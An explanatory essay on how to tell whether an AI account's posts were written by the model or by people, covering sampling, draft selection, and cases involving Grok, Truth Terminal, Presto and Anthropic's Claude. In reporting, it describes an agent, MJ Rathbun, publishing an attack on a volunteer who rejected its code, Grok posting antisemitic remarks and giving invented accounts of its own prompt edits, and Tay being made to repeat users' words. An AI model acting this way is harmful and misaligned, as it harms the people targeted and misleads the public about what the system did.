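# Verifying that an AI account's posts came from the model and not from a person

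## What has to be true for a post to be the model's own?

An AI account is a public account whose operator (the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it) presents its posts as the output of an AI model. Some answer people on social networks, as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, does on X. Others belong to software agents, programs that let a language model act online with little supervision. These agents write blogs, submit code, or talk to one another on Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened in January 2026. A few accounts are characters with a following of their own. The best known is Truth Terminal, which the researcher Andy Ayrey built on an open model and released on X. Traders created a cryptocurrency token based on its jokes, and according to CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, the tokens allotted to Truth Terminal became worth over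 a million dollars.

Readers of an AI account see a name, some text and a time. The post would look the same if a person had written the text, told the model exactly what to write, edited the model's draft or chosen it from many others. "The AI said it" is shorthand for several separate facts about how the post was produced, which are easiest to distinguish by following one post from start to finish.

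### From trigger to publication

Something has to start the program. A chatbot that replies to people starts when a user sends a message, and an agent usually starts on a timer. OpenClaw, the agent program underneath Moltbook, wakes its agents on a schedule that the user can set, every 30 minutes by default, according to *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026). An operator can also wake the agent by hand, which is already a small intervention because an agent that starts just after a news event is more likely to write about it.

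The program then assembles the context, meaning everything the model receives before it writes. The context begins with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that may specify a name, a tone and a list of opinions. The rest is notes saved from earlier sessions, recent messages, and any web pages the program has fetched. The operator controls most of this, and readers of the post see almost none of it.

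Next, the program passes the context to the model, which often runs on the servers of a provider, the company that operates the model and returns its output. A model's weights, the (typically billions of) numbers it learned in training, distinguish it from every other model. The model uses them to compute a score for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random in proportion to them, a step called sampling. The chosen token is added to the context, and the calculation repeats until the text is complete.

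Operators can adjust how the model's next token is drawn. The most common setting, temperature, divides every token's score by a number *T* before the scores are converted to probabilities, so a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at *T* = 1. The probabilities become 94% and 6% at *T* = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at *T* = 2. An operator can therefore make an unusual remark more or less common without changing the model or its instructions.

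The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million, so two runs on the same context seldom produce the same paragraph. But the randomness comes from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so someone who has the weights, the full context and the seed can in principle run the model again and get the same text. This check is called replay.

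Once there is a draft, the program may publish it immediately, or the operator may ask for nine more and choose one, or rewrite the second sentence. The text then goes to the website, which accepts it from anyone who presents the account's password or its access key (a long secret string that programs use in place of a password) and cannot tell where the words came from.

Two cryptographic tools can partly help with verification. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An operator can publish the hash of a system prompt today and the prompt itself next year, and anyone can then confirm that the two match. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given text, and that anyone can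 check with a matching public key. It shows that the key's holder signed exactly those words, but a person who holds the key can also produce a valid signature for a sentence they typed by hand.

### Five claims

A reader who takes a post to be the model's own is believing five things at once:

- A language model wrote the text.
- It was the model that the account names.
- The model ran under the disclosed configuration, meaning the version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings that the operator says the account uses.
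- No person dictated, edited or selected the text.
- Only the program could post to the account.

Here, a model "wrote" a text if the sampling procedure above produced it, whatever the context had asked for. This minimal definition is useful because it keeps the question of who decided on the words separate.

A language model can write a post without anyone interfering, and the post can still carry the wrong model's name, even if the operator rented the model in good faith. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes a provider can make behind the same product name: using a smaller model when demand is high, storing weights at lower precision, shortening the context, using a different hidden prompt, or reusing a stored answer. Each change saves the provider money, and customers cannot detect occasional substitutions from the text alone.

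### One sentence by six routes

The table shows six ways an invented post, "I have asked the company not to retire me," could reach the public, and how each way affects each claim.

| Route | A language model wrote it | It was the named model | Disclosed configuration | Nobody dictated, edited or selected | Only the program could post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted output, first draft published | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds if no person has the password or key |
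| A person types it | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| "Repeat this exactly" | holds | holds | holds | fails | can hold |
| A person edits a draft | holds in part | holds in part | holds in part | fails | fails |
| A person picks the best of many drafts | holds | holds | holds | fails | can hold |
| Secretly changed system prompt | holds | holds | fails | holds, unless the prompt contains the sentence | can hold |

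The simplest way for a person to post as the model is to type the post themselves, which requires only the account's password. The claim that only the model can post is therefore false once a person has the password, even if they never use it. In *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion…*, Ettinger reported in October 2024 that Ayrey had the log-ins for Truth Terminal's account, said he did not post to it, and had deleted two posts. This may all be true, but readers have only Ayrey's word for it. They would not have to rely on his word if no person could log in to the account.

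The instruction "Repeat this exactly" creates an awkward case because a person supplies the words, yet the post passes nearly every technical check. The named model produced every token under the advertised settings, and the provider could truthfully sign the output. Replay would also succeed, and more dependably than with a spontaneous remark. The instruction pushes the probability of each successive token close to 1, so even a run with a fresh seed will probably give the same sentence. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in 2016, would echo whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and a press report held by the AI Incident Database traces many of its nastiest posts to that. Anyone could read those instructions in the thread, but an operator's private message to the same effect leaves no public sign.

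Dictation has milder forms. A person can specify the content and leave the wording to the model. For example, one user got Grok to "write a heartfelt apology", and news outlets reported it as an admission. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) recounts that other users, meanwhile, were getting "a defiant non-apology" from the same account. An operator with direct access to the model can also write the opening words of its reply and let it continue, a technique called prefilling. If the opening words are "I have asked the company", the rest of the sentence is fairly predictable.

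Editing makes the claims about the model unclear because part of the text is no longer its output. In 2020, *The Guardian* ran an essay under the byline of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and the editors spliced together what they considered the best parts of each. They published neither the full originals nor a list of the changes, so, as The Next Web (2020) complained, outsiders could not judge whether the piece was mainly GPT-3's or the editors'. The table also marks editing as a failure of access, even when the program still does the posting, because anyone who can change a few words between the model and the website can change all of them.

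A secret change to the system prompt affects posts more indirectly. The operator doesn't edit the posts, but adds a line such as "you fear being retired and bring it up when you can", and the model then writes posts that follow it, perhaps for weeks. One bad line can matter a good deal. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that when Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI blamed an instruction in the system prompt rather than the underlying model. If the operator had published the line about retirement, readers could have discounted the post accordingly, and all five claims might have held.

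### The arithmetic of choosing among drafts

Selection deserves a closer look, since it lets a person decide what an account says without writing anything. Suppose that 5% of the drafts a model gives on some context contain a striking claim. An operator who always publishes the first draft will publish such a claim one time in twenty. An operator who calls for 50 drafts and goes looking will come away empty-handed only if all 50 lack it. With independent draws the chance of that is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the search succeeds with probability

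1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

Even when the model writes every word, a person can influence what the account says by generating many drafts and posting one that makes a striking claim. If each draft has probability *p* of making the claim, the chance that at least one of *n* independent drafts makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 39% for 50 drafts and over 99% for 500. Pressing "regenerate" until the claim appears has the same effect and takes 1/*p* drafts on average, which is 100 in this case.

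A post is weaker evidence about the model when the operator chooses it from many drafts. Suppose one model makes a claim in 5% of its drafts and another makes it in 0.5%. If both accounts publish first drafts, a post making the claim is ten times as likely to come from the first model. If both operators choose from 50 drafts, the chances that at least one draft makes the claim are 92% and 22%, a ratio of about four. At 1,000 drafts both chances are above 99%, and the post no longer helps a reader tell the two models apart.

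A selected post can still contain very little information from the selector. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models, proves that a choice among *N* fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, which is three bits for eight candidates and so under six for 50 drafts. The paper also warns that a low bit count is not reassuring, since a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

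A second measure is how far picking the best of *n* drafts shifts the output from the model's ordinary behaviour. The usual formula is log(*n*) − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms. It gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares this formula with exact values. For 50 drafts it gives 2.9, or 4.2 in bits. The true divergence can be smaller when the model has few different things to say. With *L* equally likely replies, for example, it can never exceed log(*L*), however many drafts the operator requests. Either way, the divergence grows slowly with *n*, and the model would occasionally produce any selected draft on its own, so selection leaves very little human style in the text to detect.

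Those small numbers assume one choice per post. Ayrey described a more involved procedure to CIP, saying "I select branches". He finds the promising parts, generates continuations and works his way down. Twenty successive choices among eight continuations can convey 60 bits, enough to single out one text from about 10^18. With enough branch points, selection becomes close to dictation, limited only by what the model offers at each step. It is hard to say how finely Ayrey steered. The International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that he insisted the bot's "tweets are its own" but acknowledged filtering its responses before posting. These statements are consistent under the five claims, because the model can have written the posts even if a person selected them.

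An operator can also select posts after publication, since deleting the dull ones later leaves much the same page as filtering them out beforehand. A program could also do the selecting, by scoring each draft and publishing the highest-scoring one. This is not human intervention if the operator has disclosed the scoring rule as part of the configuration, but if the rule is secret, the claim about configuration fails.

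### Is it all a matter of degree?

One objection to this sorting is that people are behind everything such accounts do. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai as saying that "humans are involved at every step of the process", including publication. Somebody creates the account, picks the model and writes the prompt. On this view, no post is made purely by a model, and one can only ask how much people contributed to it.

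Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, likewise describe a continuum, from "be helpful" to an order to post a given text in a given place at 3pm. They argue that outsiders cannot tell where on it a post falls. For any post that an agent produced unprompted, some private instruction would have led it to produce the same post at the same time, so nothing an observer can record (text, time, community, votes, replies) can settle whether there was such an instruction. They state this as a conjecture about single posts, and it is hard to fault as a claim about certainty, but it does not make the two explanations equally likely. They also grant that a reply to fresh news points towards the machine if it was posted faster than a person could have composed and sent an instruction, and that platforms could resolve part of the problem by disclosing system prompts.

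The reply to the matter-of-degree view starts from that last concession. How much credit a person deserves for a post may well be a question of degree, but it is a question of fact whether a given message told the model what to write, whether the system prompt on the server matched the published one, and who had the password. Writing a prompt is human work, but a prompt the operator has disclosed breaks none of the five claims. Greyling's observation is true of nearly every agent, so it can't be used to distinguish an agent left to itself from one that a person is using to post their own words.

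MJ Rathbun, an OpenClaw agent, offered code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After the volunteer Scott Shambaugh turned it down, a long attack on him appeared on the agent's blog. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered or reviewed the piece, saying the agent ran on timers and short messages such as "respond how you want". In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand in a chat window.

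Those odds mostly concern one claim, that nobody dictated, edited or selected the text. A single verdict of "75% autonomous" would have hidden how different the other four claims look. Shambaugh's evidence makes it very likely that a language model wrote the piece. Which model is unknown, since the operator switched among several from several providers. The configuration was not fixed, because the agent could edit the file that set its personality, and the operator could not say when lines such as "Don't stand down" had been added. The claim about access was false, because the operator was able to upload a statement to the same blog.

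### What each checker can see

The public can see the text of the posts, their timestamps and anything else that happened publicly. This is enough to expose dictation when the instruction appears in the same thread, and to show that a supposedly spontaneous remark answered someone's question. For everything else in the table, the public depends on what the operator chooses to reveal.

A user who can question the account can do a little more. Asking it to repeat a nonsense sentence shows whether strangers can dictate what it says. Asking whether it wrote an earlier post is of limited use. In a similar test, described in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked eight models at the end of a conversation whether someone had inserted any of the replies attributed to them, and compared the results with the 50% expected from guessing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026)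 describes a test in which a model was told there was an even chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and had to judge whether they had. It concludes that models trained as assistants do recognise their own output. But even a model that was very good at this could not tell that someone had chosen its post from 50 drafts, because the 49 discarded drafts never enter the context of later conversations. Nor could it detect an edit made on the way to the website if the program saves only the original. The operator can also dictate the model's answer to the question, just as they can dictate a post.

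A better experiment is to query the model directly instead of testing the account. If the operator has published the configuration and the prompt that led to the post, a user can generate 50 drafts and count how many contain the post's striking claim. Several matches suggest that the model could easily have made the claim in a first draft. Finding none doesn't rule this out, because even if the model made the claim in nearly 6% of drafts, a sample of 50 would contain no matches one time in twenty.

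An auditor has records and access to the model, so they can read the private messages, compare the hash of the system prompt in use with the published one, and try a replay. If the model's weights are secret, this takes the provider's cooperation. Song points out that checks that re-run the model or compare its internal calculations need the weights, the readable context and the sampling seed, and a paying customer never has all of these. The auditor cannot see anything that happened outside the records. If an operator tries 50 drafts in a separate window and then tells the account to repeat the best one, the log shows only one draft and one suspicious instruction. If the operator instead re-runs the account's own program repeatedly and saves only the run that came out well, the log doesn't contain that instruction either.

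A court can seek that missing part by compelling the provider to hand over its own logs, which may contain 50 requests where the operator's contain one. It can also demand log-in records from the platform and private messages from the operator, and question people under oath. But it works slowly, only after somebody has brought a case, and with whatever evidence has survived by then. Shambaugh had no activity logs beyond what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. A court investigating the same attack could have asked for the rest, but it would have had to ask several companies, because the operator had spread the work across providers so that none of them could see all of it.

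## Why would anyone credit or blame a model for a person's words?

People who publish their own words under a model's name usually stand to gain credit or escape blame. A joke, an essay or a scientific result attracts more attention if a machine seems to have produced it unaided, and attention can bring money, as it did for Truth Terminal. A cruel or false statement does less damage to the person behind it if readers think software wrote it.

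Either motive can also lead people to name a person instead of the model. A company that sells a model would rather blame an embarrassing post on a careless employee than on its product, and a comedian who has advertised a script as AI-made may want to claim authorship if there is a lawsuit. Operators usually know best who wrote a post, but they also have the most to gain or lose from the answer.

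### When people pose as the AI

In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy* released "George Carlin: I'm Glad I'm Dead", a special in which an imitation of the late comedian performed new material. The hosts, Will Sasso and Chad Kultgen, presented it as the work of an AI, also called Dudesy, trained on decades of Carlin's routines. This AI was the premise of their whole show. Fortune (2024) reported that Kultgen had told an interviewer the podcast was "created by, controlled by and written by, to some degree," an artificial intelligence, but had declined to name the company that programmed it. Carlin's daughter Kelly accepted the hosts' account of the special and wrote that no machine would ever replace her father's genius.

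Carlin's estate sued on January 25. Akin Gump's *A "George Carlin" Special Sparks Controversy* lists the estate's claims as copyright infringement and violation of California's right of publicity, which protects a person's name, voice and likeness from commercial use. A spokeswoman for Sasso then changed the story, telling *The New York Times* that Dudesy was a fictional character and that the special "was completely written by Chad Kultgen", according to PC Gamer's *George Carlin's estate sues over ghoulish AI routine*. On this account, the only AI in the performance was a voice generator that someone had fed Kultgen's script. Smithsonian Magazine's *George Carlin AI Imitation Case Reaches Settlement* reports that the two sides settled and the hosts took the video down.

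The second story is more believable, but it came from the same side as the first and was just as convenient. The estate alleged that the hosts had used Carlin's copyrighted recordings to train an AI, and that claim is much weaker if a person wrote the jokes. The settlement also let everyone avoid a trial, where a court might have examined drafts or software.

The evidence is much better where a company has made such claims to investors, because US authorities can then demand its records. Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first version built on Presto's own technology could not process any order without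 a person. Software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker in the Philippines, India or elsewhere read the text and entered the order, and software converted the confirmation back into speech, so the customer never heard the worker.

Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. The SEC found that this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. With the original version, staff might have stepped in on fewer than 5% of orders while workers abroad entered all of them. A more advanced version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, still needed a person to enter about 70% of orders. Several executives had objected internally to how the company presented these figures. One complained in January 2023 that investors were hearing about the AI's accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto raised about $65 million in two private share sales during the period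 when, according to the SEC, its statements were misleading.

Presto had also claimed another company's speech technology as its own. Every unit in service ran on that technology until September 2022. In the terms used for AI accounts, Presto's claims about the named model and about human intervention were both false. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop but imposed no fine, which Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) attributes to the company's poor finances and its cooperation.

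US prosecutors allege a more deliberate deception at Nate, a shopping app that claimed to use AI to complete purchases on any retail site. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases. The indictment says the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and told staff it was a trade secret. Investors put in more than $40 million. These remain allegations, and MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* reported Saniger's plea in December 2025.

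Neither Presto nor Nate ran an AI account, but an operator of one could use similarly misleading wording. "Nobody at the company edits the posts" is literally true if a contractor edits them. Customers of either company had little chance of noticing, and the evidence that mattered was internal messages between executives in one case and an internal dashboard in the other.

### How much of a discovery was Claude's?

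A dispute in autumn 2026 was about how much direction people can give before a result stops being the model's. On September 23, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats, similar in layout to those in CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called it a "Claude-led discovery".

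Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the search, in which about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read. Anthropic says that its staff supplied the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work, and that the copies judged for themselves which candidates looked interesting.

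Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking them and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search involved much more human direction and prior knowledge than Anthropic's description implies. Anthropic denies that its team learned from his conversations, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

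Other scientists disagreed about the same point. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that such systems do "grunt work" very well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up four of the paper's six authors. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had changed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and decided for itself what mattered in the data. Both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic writes in the same announcement that it wants biology in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". It also says that a single team handles everything from training Claude in biology to running experiments. So expert knowledge can enter through the training as well as the prompt, and a log of the 21 hours would show only what came through the prompt.

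Press accounts differed in whom they described as making the discovery. Bassi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the AI had made it "mostly on its own". Hunt (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the company's laboratory had used agents to find the pattern. Bassi's readers will probably credit the model and Hunt's the biologists, although neither article's wording contradicts the basic facts.

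Unlike the Carlin special, this case offers no evidence that a person wrote what Anthropic attributed to Claude. The uncertainty is about how much people steered Claude and how the published results were selected. An auditor would want the full prompt, any earlier searches that found nothing, and a record of who chose this system from the 20 reports. Anthropic also published one agent's comment on first seeing the DNA, in which the agent called it "spectacular". A person or a program must have selected that comment from the output of 950 agents.

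### Grok's account in 2025

Blame is harder to document than credit, because when an operator successfully passes off a person's statement as the model's, the public doesn't find out. The fullest public record concerns Grok. Three times in 2025, xAI had to explain posts or answers that had embarrassed the company.

In February, users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI let them read. It told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change without asking anyone (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*). He added that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. Users could confirm that the line existed, but they had to rely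 on Babuschkin for who had added it and why.

The second episode began early on May 14, when Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, such as those about a baseball player's salary and the changing name of HBO's streaming service. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" made to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning by someone who had bypassed the company's review process. The change directed the model to give a particular response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what happened to the person responsible. The company promised to publish its system prompts, stop staff from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

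A perfect detector of AI text would have flagged neither case, although people had secretly intervened in both. The May instruction came close to dictation, and it took less work than typing each reply, since one edit changed the replies to many people who didn't know that anyone had chosen the subject.

When CNBC asked Grok during the episode whether someone had programmed it to promote the claim, Grok denied it. After xAI's statement, the account told a user that "some rogue employee at xAI tweaked my prompts without permission". It added, "I didn't do anything", and said it had only followed its script. When another user hinted that the employee might be Musk, it replied that this was unlikely because Musk was too busy. NDTV (2025) prints these exchanges. Neither the denial nor the later explanation is a firsthand account, because a language model does not remember who edited its instructions.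 It can repeat what is in its context, which by the time of the later explanation probably included xAI's statement and the discussion around it.

Even so, NDTV opened its report by saying that xAI had blamed a "rogue employee", which was the chatbot's phrase, although the xAI post it quotes mentions only an unauthorised modification. NDTV also wrote that CNN had asked the chatbot about the employee's fate and that "the company did not respond". Reporters had already used the phrase for the February incident, but a reader of the May coverage could easily believe that xAI had accused an individual when the accusation had come from its chatbot.

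On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off its replies that day. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neither X nor xAI answered a request for comment. That night a post on the Grok account began, "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok". Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) treated it as a company statement, which it almost certainly was, but the apology appeared under the chatbot's name, which added to the confusion about who wrote the account's posts.

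A longer apology followed on the same account late on July 11. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the apology attributed the problem to an update made at about 11 p.m. on July 7, which had restored old instructions for 16 hours. xAI said it had removed lines from the prompt one at a time to find the ones responsible. One told the model that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reply "just like a human". The instructions also led Grok to match the tone of the thread it was replying to, even when that tone was hateful.

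Reporters had to work out who had written the apology. Ha (2025), in *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’*, first said that the chatbot had apologised, then judged that the posts "appear to be an official statement from xAI" and not an explanation generated by the AI. Gánem (2025), in *xAI Apologizes for Grok’s Fueling of Hate Speech*, thought it "seems to be human-written". Both were probably right, because a chatbot would not normally know the time of an internal update or the results of an internal experiment. But a person could have given a model those details and asked for a draft, or a model could have invented them.

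Soon afterwards the chatbot was replying again, on the same subject and in a similar voice. The table lists the posts in order.

| When | Post on the Grok account | Likely author | Main clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A "rogue employee" changed the prompt | Model | Joking reply to a user |
| July 8, 2025 | "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok" | xAI staff | Refers to Grok in the third person |
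| July 11, 2025 | Long apology with a technical explanation | xAI staff | Details of an internal investigation |
| Later in July 2025 | "We fixed a bug" | Model | Reply to a user who mocked the fix |
| About New Year 2026 | Apology for a sexualised image of children | Model | A user had asked for it |

The word "we" appears in both the model's posts and the company's, so it doesn't identify the author. The two company statements also show that the claim about access was false, since people at xAI could evidently post from the account. Labeling the company's statements or posting them from a separate account would have prevented most of the trouble with little effort.

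Reporters had avoided this mistake in July, but six months later many of them made it when covering an apology that a user had ordered from Grok. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects the headlines: Reuters reported what "Grok says", CNBC that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem, and Newsweek that it had apologised. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) searched the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk for an official acknowledgement and found none. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported both xAI's response to the press, "Legacy Media Lies", and a much more conciliatory post from Grok about the company's safeguards.

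Techdirt called this coverage malpractice by journalists who did not understand how a language model works. That criticism is fair for anyone who had seen the user's request. But the account's history gave readers some reason to take the post seriously, because it had carried a real corporate apology the previous summer. xAI got headlines about contrition and repairs without promising anything. Techdirt found no sign that the company was fixing the problem, and cited a review by *Wired* that counted at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or states of undress in under five minutes, days after the "apology".

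xAI did not use its model as a scapegoat in 2025. It blamed an employee in February and an unauthorised change in May. In July it blamed old code rather than the model. Musk also said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which shifted some of the responsibility to them. All of these explanations protect the product. They may be true, though the historian Angus Johnston, whom Ha quotes, called the July explanation "easily falsified". The change logs that would test them were inside the company.

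### Do audiences accept the excuse?

Legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2019 for what a guilty person gains when fakes become common and real evidence is easier to deny. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using five survey experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation, and all rated their support for the politician. The false denial raised support among the politician's opponents as well as supporters, and it worked better than an apology or silence. It had little effect when participants watched video of the scandal.

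The difference between text and video matters here because most posts by AI accounts are text. But the experiments tested a denial that the event had happened. An operator who says "the bot wrote it" admits that the post is real and disputes only who wrote it. That claim might be easier to believe, or it might lead people to ask who set up the bot.

In *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi ran eight experiments in which people learned that a brand had caused harm through an error. Participants judged the brand less harshly if an algorithm had made the error than if a person had, because they saw the algorithm as having less of a mind and so as less responsible. This effect shrank when the algorithm had human features such as a name. The personality that wins an AI account followers may therefore also make it less effective for the operator to blame the model.

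Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*. Across eight studies of sexist hiring, people were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable, and they gave companies less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality than when staff did. This is compatible with the incentive to claim credit, because Dudesy's hosts wanted people to marvel that a machine could write comedy at all, whereas the participants were judging whether a company had behaved well.

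A third line of work concerns the operators. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so lying was profitable. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could hand the reporting to a machine by setting a general goal, anywhere from accuracy to profit, only 12 to 16% stayed honest. They could set such a goal without telling the machine to lie. A vague line in a system prompt likewise lets an operator feel less responsible, and the anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the coding agent that attacked a volunteer, relied on something similar when denying responsibility.

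None of these experiments tested whom readers blame when a person's words appear under a chatbot's name. They make it likely that attributing a bad post to software reduces anger at the company behind it, but they don't show by how much for an account like Grok's, whose owner is famous and whose personality is designed to seem human.

### Do courts accept it?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that he could claim a bereavement discount after the flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission", held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about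 C$650 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because a company that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions should be responsible for the answers.

California has put part of that reasoning into law. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to operators as well as providers. The law does not create a new right to sue, and the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. Defendants keep their other defences, such as arguing that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

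In US defamation law, blaming the model can help a defendant because the plaintiff generally has to prove fault. A private person generally has to show that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An employee who writes a false statement about a senator may well know it is false. If software generates and posts the same statement overnight, its operator can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody read it before it was published. So if the employee's authorship stays hidden, the senator loses the best evidence of actual malice.

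*Walters v. OpenAI* shows how demanding the fault requirement can be. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim, did not believe it and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, could not reasonably have taken the output as fact. It also found no proof of negligence or actual malice, and no damages that Walters could recover.

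The ruling may not carry over to a public AI account, because thousands of strangers can read a post on X without seeing any warning, and some will believe it. It also came from a single state trial court, so it does not bind other courts. But the part about fault would apply to an operator who had taken reasonable care and did not know what the model was going to write. AB 316 would not help a Californian claimant much against that operator, because it bars only the defence that the AI acted on its own.

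A company that openly blames its chatbot gets little legal protection. The law offers rather more to a person who secretly writes the post and then claims not to have known about it, but only if the secret isn't discovered during a lawsuit. Once a court has the provider's records, the lack of any request to the model that produced the post would be damaging evidence.

### Must anyone say that a person wrote it?

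Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, includes three duties that protect readers from mistaking a machine for a person. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial. Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose that a person wrote a post credited to an AI.

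The duty to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest does not apply if a person has reviewed or had editorial control over the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This makes sense for newspapers, which are responsible for what they print whatever tools their reporters use. For an AI account, however, human editing can remove the duty to disclose the AI without creating a duty to disclose the editing. An account that mixes generated replies with ones written by a person could falsely label all its posts "AI" without breaching Article 50.

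General rules against deception fill some of the gap. Securities law applied to Presto because the company had misled investors. US consumer law prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and EU law similarly bans misleading consumers, so a firm could violate either by selling subscriptions to an "autonomous" character whose lines came from a copywriter. These rules apply only when there is a sale or an investment, and they can be enforced only if somebody discovers the deception. A hobbyist breaks none of them by typing a bot's posts to amuse followers, as long as they sell nothing and defame nobody.

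## Can the text show who wrote it?

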